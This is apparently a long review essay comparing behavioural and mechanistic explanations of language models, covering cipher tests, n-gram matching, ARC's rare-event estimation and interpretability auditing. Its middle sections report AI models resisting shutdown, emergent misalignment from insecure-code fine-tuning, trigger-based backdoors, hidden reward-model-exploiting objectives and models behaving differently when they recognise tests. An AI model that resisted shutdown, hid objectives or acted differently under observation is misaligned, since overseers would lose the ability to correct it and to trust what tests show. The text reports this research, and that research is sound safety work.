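*The limited upside of interpretability* applies the same idea to AI safety. It argues that a very capable system interacting with its surroundings will probably be irreducible, so studying its circuits won't predict its behaviour more efficiently than running it in the same surroundings. Only coarse models would reliably predict behaviour in new situations, and their predictions would be limited in scope. The post compares studying circuits to the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its cells upwards, which it says failed for this reason.

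A commenter replied that detailed knowledge of a system can allow coarse predictions about it. Particular questions about an irreducible system may still have short answers, even though there is no shortcut to predicting everything it will do. Someone who found that the chess program AlphaZero searches ahead and gives high scores to winning positions could predict that it plays well without having seen a game, though nobody can predict its every move without running it. Similarly, researchers might discover that a model checks whether it is still in a test environment, and that changing the result of that check changes its behaviour.

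## Explaining behaviour without opening the model

The commenter could predict that AlphaZero plays well from one coarse fact about how it works inside. Researchers can sometimes learn similarly useful coarse facts without looking inside a model. They can ask what task the developers trained it on, count how often something appears in its training text, or change its instructions and compare the answers. Scaling laws don't require looking inside either, but they predict average loss, and people who ask why a model did something usually want to know about a particular answer it gave.

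### What next-word prediction leaves behind

Developers train language models mainly to predict the next word of internet text, but people use them for other things. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked what habits we should expect this training to produce. They borrowed their method from biology. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds in the ground each year and retrieve them months later, while scrub jays rely less on stored seeds. A biologist could guess from this difference alone that nutcrackers have better spatial memory, and experiments confirm it.

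One of their predictions was that a model would do worse when the right answer is an improbable string of words, even on tasks where probability shouldn't matter. The argument uses Bayes' rule. Finding the most probable output for a given input is the same as finding the output that maximises

P(input | output) · P(output).

The first factor measures how well the output accounts for the input, and the second how common the output is in general. A coded message has only one correct decoding, so for a perfect decoder the first factor is zero for every other sentence. For a model that has learned the code imperfectly, the first factor is above zero for several sentences. If the right sentence fits the message 100 times better than a rival and the two are equally common, the model gives the right one 100 times the probability of the rival. If the rival is 1,000 times as common, the model gives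 the rival 10 times the probability of the right one. McCoy and colleagues use this calculation to describe the problem that models have to solve, which is Marr's computational level. They don't claim that models carry it out.

To test the prediction, they asked GPT-4 to decode messages in rot-13, a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet. They used three sets of sentences. The first was ordinary news text, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second, a language model replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and for the third, they shuffled the words of the second. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. The table also includes three other tasks they gave GPT-4. In each row, the procedures for the two columns are equally simple.

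| Task | What varies | Accuracy when it is common or probable | Accuracy when it is rare or improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encode in rot-13 | the input | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | the version of the task | 42% | 23% |

The last row illustrates another prediction, that models do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

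Memory could also explain the cipher result, since a model has probably seen common words in rot-13 many times and rare ones hardly ever. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found signs of such memorisation in GPT-4o. When English words were shifted by three letters, the model decoded the first, second and third letters about equally well, whereas in every other condition its accuracy fell from one letter to the next. It may have memorised how whole words look under that shift. But memorised code words can't explain the results for reversing a list, which involves no code, so a preference for probable text must be at least part of the explanation.

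### The same test on a reasoning model

Since GPT-4, developers have trained models on much more than next-word prediction. OpenAI optimised o1, released in 2024, to work through problems step by step before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1's accuracy still depended on how probable the correct answer was. On shift ciphers, it ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. This suggests that the reasoning training had not replaced the tendencies learned from next-word prediction.

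The effect of task rarity had almost disappeared, but the researchers suspected the tasks had become too easy to show it. They made sorting harder by choosing words that all start with "i", and o1 then did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. They also compared rot-13 with a rarer cipher, a shift of 12. The model scored about the same on both when the answer was a probable sentence, but worse on the shift of 12 when it wasn't.

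OpenAI did not let users read o1's reasoning, but reported how many tokens it took. When o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words, it was right 100% of the time, and with second letters it was right 99.9% of the time. Using second letters still took far more tokens, so token counts can reveal a difference between tasks even when accuracy is nearly the same.

The prediction about improbable answers held after a change in training that might well have refuted it, which is good evidence for the account. McCoy and colleagues attribute o1's improvement to its training in reasoning and its remaining errors to next-word prediction, but their theory doesn't predict how large either effect should be. They accept that a full analysis would have to include every kind of training a model has had, which gets harder as developers add more kinds. Griffiths and colleagues point out that both people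 and language models let what they know about the world interfere with judging whether an argument is logically valid, so the habit isn't unique to machines.

In a more recent study, the researchers try to measure a model's preferences directly. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. A random string hides no message, so all 26 shifts are equally plausible and any preference must come from the model. Their method compares the log-probability of each shift with that of a reference shift and treats the difference as

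y = u + δ + noise,

where δ is the evidence in the prompt and u is the model's standing preference. With random strings δ is zero, and the estimate of u is close to the average of y. If a model typically gives a shift of 13 four times the probability of a shift of 25, the reference, then u for 13 is about ln 4, or 1.39.

The models, versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2, all had clearly uneven preferences, which differed from model to model. This fits the earlier work, but it doesn't show that these preferences cause mistakes on real messages. Cheng and colleagues developed the method to study social stereotypes, using questions whose text leaves the answer open. They stress that u summarises behaviour and that the network need not store such a list.

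### Predicting the next word by counting

An explanation based on the task can predict which answers will be hard, but not what the model will answer. One based on the training data can be more specific. The simplest way to use the data is to look up what usually followed the last few words. A sequence of n tokens is called an n-gram, and in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) Timothy Nguyen tested how much of a transformer's behaviour can be reproduced by rules based on n-gram counts.

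Nguyen compared a transformer's predictions with those of rules based on how often each token followed a given context in the training data. If the text so far is "the girl saw a red", one rule might use only "a red" and predict "ball", because that word followed most often. Another might use "saw a" plus any word, and predict "bird" for the same reason. The rules used up to seven tokens of context and could skip some of them or let any token stand in their place. For each piece of text, Nguyen took the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's and checked whether both had the same top prediction. They did in 79% of cases for a model trained on simple children's stories, and in 68% for one trained on Wikipedia.

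These figures are easy to misread because Nguyen chose the rule after seeing what the transformer predicted. In the example, the second rule counts as a success if the transformer prefers "bird", and the first does if it prefers "ball". With so many rules to choose from, one will often agree with the transformer. For most of the transformer's top predictions, some simple count matches, but this result doesn't explain how to choose the count beforehand. A complete explanation would also have to include how the transformer, in effect, selects one.

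The rules matched the transformer's predictions best where several training runs of the same model gave similar predictions for the next token. Early in training, the transformer's predictions resembled those of rules with very short contexts, and later they shifted towards those of rules with longer contexts.

Counting fails for long contexts because most of the sequences a user might write never occurred in training. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 8 × 10^32 possible sequences of seven. The share of top predictions that counts reproduce may also be a poor measure of how well they reproduce the answers people care about. A model of short phrases could predict many of the words in "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", but to give the final "8", it would need nearly the same phrase in its training data. Claude reached the answer through the intermediate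 concept "spider", which it did not write out.

### Why some models resisted shutdown

Counting helps little when behaviour depends on an unusual situation, so researchers have to experiment with the prompt instead. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that several models sabotaged a mechanism that was about to shut them down. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated the cause in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025).

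Their version of the scenario gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems. The model runs a command called next_task to get each problem and has to submit all its answers at the end. On the third call, it receives a warning that the next call will shut the machine down. A model that obeys and allows the shutdown therefore can't finish its work.

The model may resist because it values its own survival, or because it has two conflicting instructions and can't tell which matters more. If survival is the motive, resistance should persist when the instructions are clear, grow when more is at stake, and appear even when the work is already done. If the conflict is the cause, removing it should end the resistance. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and counted how often the model's next action was to call next_task.

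| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| User says that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| User says that shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the answers are in | 100% |

The clarified instructions also removed resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. Gemini's written reasoning is consistent with this. When it didn't comply after being told to, it always wrote that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. In 89% of the cases where it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it also wondered whether getting round the shutdown was the real challenge.

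Most of the 93% of runs without compliance in the table's first row were not sabotage, since the count includes runs in which the model only looked at a file or tried to submit early. The change from 84% to 100% reflects two clarifications. The Google DeepMind researchers noticed that the model sometimes thought the way to accept shutdown was to do nothing, so they also told it to keep calling next_task. Palisade's own clearer instructions had not eliminated resistance, and they worked less well than Google DeepMind's when Google DeepMind tested them. The result therefore depends on the exact wording. The Google DeepMind researchers take this as further evidence that the scenario is too sensitive to instructions to measure a desire to survive, though they don't rule out a mild one.

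A commenter accepted the study's data but not its description of them. The commenter thinks the model recognizes that a shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal, but gives this less weight than an explicit order. A model with almost any goal has the same reason to avoid being switched off, so the commenter expects this reasoning to strengthen as developers train models on longer tasks. A respondent distinguished a model that protects the task it has just been given from one that would protect itself whatever the task, and argued that the experiment is no evidence for the second.

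The experiment can't settle this dispute, because both sides expect the model to comply once the task is finished or the order is explicit. Their predictions might differ if the order stayed equally clear while the task became more important. If the model was only confused, the task's importance shouldn't matter, but if it weighs its goal against the order, it should resist again at some point.

### Changing one motive at a time

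The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* notes that researchers find worrying behaviour by searching for it, so they don't know how common it is in ordinary use, and that the behaviour often could have a harmless explanation. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* adds that conflicting instructions and unintended hints in a test can produce the behaviour, in which case the investigation reveals only a flaw in the test.

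*Why did my model do that?*, by Aditya and Gerson, extended the approach to cases with several plausible motives, without examining the model's internals. In one scenario, a model has to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files include a legal review, which reveals that the company's main client uses its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi K2.5 disclosed such concerns in the email in 65% of runs, but in none when the researchers replaced the review with dull content.

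They then removed possible reasons from the files one at a time. Disclosure fell to 35% without the ethical content, and removing either the legal risk or the danger to investors lowered it by about ten points. It fell to about 3% only when they removed several reasons together. Ethics looks like the main motive, but the recipient's financial stake in the company seems to matter as well. In another experiment, the content stayed the same and the recipient varied. Kimi disclosed the problem in 88% of emails to the board, 29% of those to a reporter, 23% of those to a regulator and 11% of those to landlords, even though a model that cared only about the surveillance would have good reason to tell a regulator.

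Kimi's own explanations didn't reveal this, because it endorsed many motives at once, and the motives it cited most often didn't have the largest effect. Aditya and Gerson also warn that it can be hard to know what a change to the prompt changes for the model. For example, removing the word "surveillance" may make a file less shocking, less illegal and less relevant to investors at the same time.

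*Model Incrimination*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, applies a similar procedure to six scenarios. Researchers read the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses, then change the scenario to test them. They have no right answers to check against, so their standard of proof is agreement between independent experiments. By this standard, another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, takes shortcuts because it tends to prefer less effort. The researchers found no evidence that it believes it is going against the user's wishes when it does so, but because the tests were flawed, they were unsure they would have seen such evidence.

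### Characters that training selects

Each of these experiments explains one behaviour in one setting. A more general account begins with how a model trained on internet text has to imitate many different writers. The model can better continue a speech by a pirate or a nurse if it keeps track of what that person knows and wants. Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. Researchers at Anthropic developed a version of this idea in 2026, called the persona selection model. On this view, the model learns many characters, or personas, from its original training text. Further training on examples of a helpful assistant then makes some of these characters more likely and refines one of them. We can predict what the assistant will do by asking what sort of character would have behaved as the assistant did in those examples.

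We can write this as an update of probabilities. Suppose that, before further training, the assistant has a 99.9% probability of being an honest character and a 0.1% probability of being a malicious one. The training examples show it secretly putting a security flaw into a user's code. If the honest character would do this in 1% of requests and the malicious one in 50%, each example multiplies the odds of malice by 50. The probability of the malicious character rises to about 5% after one example and 71% after two. If the user had instead asked for flawed code to use in a lesson on security, both characters would supply it, so the odds wouldn't change.

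This example closely follows an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. On eight open-ended questions about other subjects, the original GPT-4o never gave harmful or hostile answers, but the fine-tuned model did about 20% of the time. Its answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment. Other researchers they surveyed before publication found the results highly surprising.

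Their control experiments are more informative than the headline figure. A model trained on secure code gave no such answers. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code when the users in the examples had asked for it for a class. The insecure code was identical, so it can't explain the change by itself. The examples differed in what the answer implied about whoever wrote it. The models trained on insecure code without the class explanation also refused harmful requests more often than models trained to accept them, yet gave more hostile answers to innocent questions, a pattern that a simple loss of safety training would not produce.

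The persona account explains these differences well but explains the rates much less well. By the calculation above, three examples should make malice almost certain, but 6,000 produced it in only a fifth of answers. The calculation omitted other characters, such as a careless programmer who means no harm. It also omitted the possibility that the model learns to write insecure code and otherwise stays the same, which fits every training example. The models were hostile more often when they had to answer in a format that resembled code, so part of what they learned depended on the setting. No version of the account yet specifies in advance how to divide the probability among these possibilities.

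If bad behaviour does damage because of what it implies about the character, then permitting the behaviour should remove that implication and limit the damage. Anthropic's researchers tested this remedy in 2025 on a model that had learned to cheat at programming tasks and had become misaligned in other ways. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but its other misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. This improvement would not be expected if cheating itself corrupted the model.

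### The same finding from inside

Everything described so far requires only the ability to train the model and read its answers. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also used a sparse autoencoder to examine GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad examples, which included insecure code and incorrect advice on health and other subjects. They looked for features that had become more active. The one that most influenced misalignment, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters.

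The original model began to give misaligned answers when the researchers strengthened this feature, and a misaligned model gave fewer of them when they weakened it. A few hundred good examples were enough to make a misaligned model behave well again.

The behavioural account already contained the idea of a bad character. The internal finding added evidence that this is more than a convenient description, because the network has a feature that corresponds to such characters, existed before the fine-tuning, and changes the answers when someone alters it. The feature also gave an early warning in some models, becoming more active when a small share of the training examples was bad, although the usual questions did not yet produce any misaligned answers.

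The study left other things unexplained. Researchers named the feature by reading the texts that activate it, so its interpretation depends on the same idea of a character that the behavioural account uses. Autoencoders of other sizes might divide the feature differently, and several related features, including one for sarcasm, also contributed. The study doesn't trace how training on insecure code strengthens the feature. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by asking models questions, not by looking inside them.

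### What tests from outside can miss

Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the user's message contained a certain trigger. It gave misaligned answers about half the time when the trigger was present and less than one time in 1,000 otherwise. A tester who didn't know the trigger would conclude from the model's answers that it was as safe as the original. Even if the tester knew that the trigger was a string of eight letters, they would have about 209 billion strings to try.

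Even a model with no hidden trigger can pass every test and still fail on rare occasions. A model that resisted shutdown in 0.3% of runs would have about a 1 in 20 chance of complying in all 1,000 runs of a test. If people ran it a million times a day, it would resist about 3,000 times a day.

A good explanation can extend what we learn from tests to new situations. If we have reason to think that resistance comes from conflicting instructions, we can look for other situations where instructions conflict and test those. But this only works if the explanation is right, and an explanation based on the same tests may miss what they missed.

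The problem is worse if a model can recognise a test. Suppose it always behaves well in the 90% of tests it recognises, but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. Testers will see misbehaviour in 1% of cases, and users, whose requests don't look like tests, will see it in 10%. Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is, as when Gemini took the shutdown warning for part of a puzzle. Researchers can set aside the runs in which a model writes that it suspects a test, but they will miss any suspicion it doesn't write down. Changing the prompt won't correct the error if the model recognises the new version too.

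## Tests that compare inside and outside explanations

Testers have to run a model about 1/p times before they are likely to see a behaviour with probability p. If knowing a network's internals is useful at all, it should help with behaviour too rare to find by testing. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, has centred its research on this hope.

### Three conditions at once

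The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent, so the probability that all three hold is 10^−18. Estimating that probability by running random inputs would take about 10^18 samples, or 32,000 years at a million samples a second. Someone who knows the detector's structure can estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the results, which takes about 3·10^6 samples, or three seconds.

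The whole saving depends on the conditions being independent. Suppose that when the first holds, the second holds half the time, and that when both hold, the third holds half the time. The true probability is then 2.5 × 10^−7, or 250 billion times the estimate, although the three separate measurements would be the same as if the conditions were independent.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried two kinds of method on small transformers. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects for the search by giving those inputs less weight. If the search makes a kind of input 1,000 times as common as usual, each success with that kind of input counts as a thousandth of a success. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs and uses the final activations to estimate how often they would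 vary enough to produce the rare output.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a version of the second method that splits each activation into a part that points towards the rare token and a remainder. The method then pairs parts from different inputs, so 10,000 inputs give 100 million combinations. This again assumes independence, but the method only makes the two parts uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. For example, a number drawn with equal probability from −1, 0 and 1 is uncorrelated with its own square, even though it determines the square.

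Both kinds of method did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. It uses the network's gradients to guide its search, so it needs the weights but not an explanation of what the network's parts do.

ARC has since adopted a more exact goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that every network has an explanation from which an algorithm can estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling can with the same computing power. The estimate has to be mechanistic, meaning that it is derived from the network's structure rather than generalised from examples. Suppose a rough argument puts a network's average output at 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs that someone tries. Sampling would put the average near 1. Without an explanation of why other inputs would give similar outputs, a mechanistic estimator would adjust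 its estimate only for those hundred.

The explanation may be as long as the network and as hard for a person to read. ARC therefore doesn't require an explanation to be shorter than what it explains, and judges it only by how much accuracy it gives for the computing power used. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

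### AlgZoo

*AlgZoo*, released by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The networks that ARC has studied the most take in a list of numbers one at a time, update a few hidden neurons after each number, and then output the position of the second-largest number.

The smallest of these has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, a and then b, so it only has to find the smaller. ARC could explain it well enough to build a perfect version by hand. After reading both numbers, the hidden neurons of the perfect version hold ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b), the same pair as in the comparing network for exclusive-or. The trained network comes very close to this. Where a and b are nearly equal, its answer depends on the sign of a weighted difference between them, and the two weights agree to about one part in 2,048. The line that separates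 its two answers is therefore tilted by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The test inputs are spread evenly in all directions, and the tilt creates a sliver of wrong answers at each end of the line, so the error rate is

(2 × 1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

This agrees closely with the measured rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

ARC also measures, in bits, how surprising the network's success remains given the explanation. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. The explanation relies on 14 bits of facts about the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 bits for comparing slopes, and 22 bits for two pairs of quantities that are each equal to within one part in 2,048. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much selection as training needed to find this network, and ARC counts that match as full understanding.

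A network with 32 parameters, which takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time, was already harder. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to produce an estimate about as efficient as sampling, and believes it more or less understands the network.

It has not managed this for a network with 432 parameters, which takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. Parts of the network are easy to interpret. For example, two of its 16 hidden neurons together track the largest number so far. When a new number x arrives, the first neuron becomes ReLU(first + second) and the second becomes ReLU(x − first − second), to a good approximation.

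| Number read | First neuron | Second neuron | Their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 9 |

Three more neurons perform similar calculations, though two leave out one of the recent numbers. ARC extended the idea into a hand-built network with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and nobody has matched them to parts of the hand-built network. The approximations also become less accurate for more complicated neurons.

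This is a respectable partial explanation by the usual standards of circuit research, but it doesn't yield the 95.3% figure. Running the network on ten thousand random inputs would estimate that figure to within about 0.2 percentage points, in less than a second on a laptop. ARC says that matching this performance mechanistically would be a major breakthrough.

### Random networks and a public contest

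The one clear win over sampling so far is on networks that nobody has trained. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, take a network with random weights and calculate its average output without running it once. They start from the distribution of the inputs, a bell curve, and work out how each layer changes it. If the total entering a ReLU neuron follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the neuron's average activation is

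μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area to the left of that point. For μ = 0 and σ = 1 this is 0.399, and 10,000 random samples would typically miss it by 0.006. Later layers no longer follow bell curves exactly, so the method also tracks cumulants. These are summary numbers of which the first two kinds are the means and the covariances, and the rest measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve.

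On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the method was more accurate than sampling over a huge range of computing budgets, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as much computation. It did even better on rare events. With roughly the computation of N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, where N plain samples would usually include no such event. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* lists the method's limits. The programs often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised them for hardware, and the method gets worse as networks get deeper. It also relies on the weights being random. In a trained network, particular high-order departures from the bell curve may matter a great deal, and someone would have to specify which ones the method should track.

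In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the problem to the public. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says the organisers strongly expect the best algorithms to avoid sampling, but they allow any method. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, scores an entry by its squared error on the last layer, and counts as little as half of that error if the entry uses less than the full budget.

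The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. Among the entries that contestants have explained publicly, the best used sampling. Some replaced random inputs with a fixed set of 66,048 directions spread very evenly. Others used the weights to identify neurons that are almost always on or off, and used their samples on the rest. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, which a contestant compiled from the public write-ups with the help of a language model, the gain from ARC's own third-order method shrank from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32.

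The internals were therefore useful, though mostly as an aid to sampling. An update to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) describes an entry that calculated the state of the ninth layer analytically and used the result to correct its sampled answer, reducing the error by 17.6%. The same team built a purely mechanistic estimator with 77% less error than ARC's third-order method, but it was still 7.94 times worse than structured sampling. These results are provisional because most contestants published nothing and the organisers had not yet announced scores on fresh networks.

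The second phase, which ends on 17 October 2026, should suit mechanistic methods better. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the new networks have 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of their method is at most proportional to (depth/width)^K when it tracks cumulants up to order K. Depth/width was 1/8 in the first phase and is 1/64 in the second, the same as in the network on which their method beat sampling. For K = 3, this makes the conjectured bound 512 times smaller. If sampling wins by a wide margin again, it will be hard to attribute the result to depth alone.

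### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour testing explanations with compact proofs, which give guarantees rather than estimates. These proofs come from 2024 work by Jason Gross and colleagues, who studied small transformers, each with a single attention head and no feedforward layer, that had learned to output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works, so this is the outside method in the comparison.

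The researchers looked inside the model and found that the head attends more strongly to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A proof can use this to skip most of the inputs. It needs to consider only the largest number, the last number (the head attends from its position) and one value for all the others, because the others are identical in the worst case. That leaves at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations.

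The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that relied on different amounts of such knowledge and applied them to 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs needed more understanding, and more faithful understanding gave a higher guaranteed accuracy. But the shortest proofs guaranteed a much lower accuracy than the networks achieved. Every explanation leaves some small terms unexplained, and a proof has to assume that they all shift the output away from the correct answer. A hundred terms of size 0.1 could add up to 10, but if their signs are random, the total is usually about 1. ARC's estimators avoid this problem by treating unexplained terms as independent, but they give no guarantee.

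Proofs can also distinguish between rival explanations. Other researchers had published conflicting accounts of networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues turned these accounts into proofs, but the proofs gave no useful guarantee. A proof based on their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, and checking it was faster than trying every input. This test is much stricter than matching a truth table, which tens of thousands of explanations could do for one tiny exclusive-or network.

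Also in 2024, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied the ReLU layer of a network that adds numbers on a circle. Nanda and colleagues had shown that such neurons approximate products of sines and cosines, but not how. Yip and colleagues found that, in a variant of the method, each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve, and the rectangles together approximate an integral with the right value. This let them bound the layer's error without checking every input. All of these proofs concern networks with one layer and a task that a person can define exactly. Nobody can write down a definition of a good answer from a chatbot, so it isn't clear what one would have to prove about a chatbot.

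### Detecting a concept that already has a name

Companies want to know whether a user's request is harmful, which is a question about one concept and one input. A linear probe classifies the request using a weighted sum of a layer's activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The probe is in effect one extra neuron attached to the model. It uses the model's internal activations but doesn't divide them into features or explain how the model computes anything.

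In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. The probes were almost perfect, even on kinds of requests absent from the training examples, such as those elaborately disguised to trick a model. A classifier based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples well. Classifiers that combined several features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probes on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half of that gap. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

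A single task might understate how useful autoencoders are. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested readable features from autoencoders on 113 datasets, choosing conditions in which the features ought to help, such as very few examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. For each dataset, they chose the best of several ordinary methods by its performance on held-back examples, then repeated the choice with autoencoder features among the options. Adding the features improved results on some datasets, but not consistently. The features also seemed good at exposing badly labelled data, but the researchers found that simpler methods could do that as well.

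Both studies compare one inside method with another, so neither is evidence for ignoring the internals. In 2025, Alex McKenzie and colleagues compared probes, which read a model's internals, with separate language models that read the conversation. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models at detecting conversations where a lot is at stake for the user, and used about a millionth of the computation. Looking inside saved computation because the model had already processed the text and the probe only had to read off the result.

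Kenny Peng and colleagues replied to the negative results later that year. They argue that autoencoders are poor tools for acting on known concepts but good for discovering unknown ones, since nobody can label examples of a concept they haven't thought of. Their best evidence comes from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, who trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of texts and selected features that predicted, for instance, which headlines attract readers. On real datasets, this method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as asking language models to propose hypotheses. The result supports the distinction, but the researchers discovered facts about headlines, not about a model. Auditing studies can test whether autoencoders are equally good at discovering unknown facts about models.

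### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up such a test by training a model to pursue an objective that it would not reveal. They first trained it on documents that described 52 invented errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One invented error was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that it had only seen described in the documents, so it had learned something like a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

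Four teams who knew none of this had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send messages to the model and did not find it.

The result doesn't clearly favour inside methods, because the successful teams had the training data as well as access to the inside of the network, and the data included documents that spelled out the errors. Only one team worked from outside, so luck or skill could also have affected the result. Marks and colleagues later reviewed the possible techniques and found that autoencoder features could reveal the model's interest in reward models, but that some purely behavioural techniques also worked. One was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation, where it was less likely to hide this interest.

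In 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues compared the tools more directly. They trained several kinds of model to keep a secret, such as the user's sex, while acting on it, then gave another language model various tools for guessing the secret. In most settings, the best tool was writing the first few words of the secret-keeping model's answer and letting it continue. Tools that read the activations also helped, but usually less.

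AuditBench, a benchmark from early 2026 on which Marks also worked, contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country. An automated investigator examines each model with a set of tools that researchers can change. It did best with outside tools, especially those that used a second language model to write many varied prompts. Inside tools sometimes helped. Several tools produced useful evidence on their own but didn't make the investigator more successful, because it failed to use them well or to draw the right conclusion. The ranking of tools may therefore change with a better investigator. The ranking may also depend on how the researchers trained the models, since behaviours learned from documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations.

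In all these experiments, a short extra stage of training planted the secret, and a few good prompts could bring it out. A model that recognises tests is a harder case for outside methods. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found internal representations related to being in a test and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios. Changing the prompt can't reliably do the same. But the intervention could have had side effects, so users wouldn't necessarily see misbehaviour at the higher rate.

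### The dispute over research strategy

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in May 2025 that the search for mechanisms is misguided. They see no reason to expect a useful account of a language model to start from its smallest parts, since meteorologists don't track molecules and psychologists rarely track nerve cells. They also doubt that anyone can reduce so large a model to an explanation simple enough for a person to grasp, and say that years of effort have produced few practical tools. They recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons.

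The detection results fit this argument well. A linear probe reads a whole layer at once, and it outperformed a dictionary of the layer's parts. The network with 432 parameters is also a problem for anyone who expects to explain networks with billions. But top-down methods like probing still use the model's internals, so Hendrycks and Hiscott are not defending black-box explanation. Probes also need labelled examples, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective doesn't have.

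Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had argued for studying internals a month earlier. He described a race between understanding models and making them more powerful, and wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, much as a brain scan does for a patient. The auditing game was an encouraging early sign, but it looks weaker now because the winners also had the training data and outside tools did best on AuditBench. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence because it changed something that testers could not reach from outside. Still, none of these experiments comes close to showing that interpretability can reliably detect most problems.

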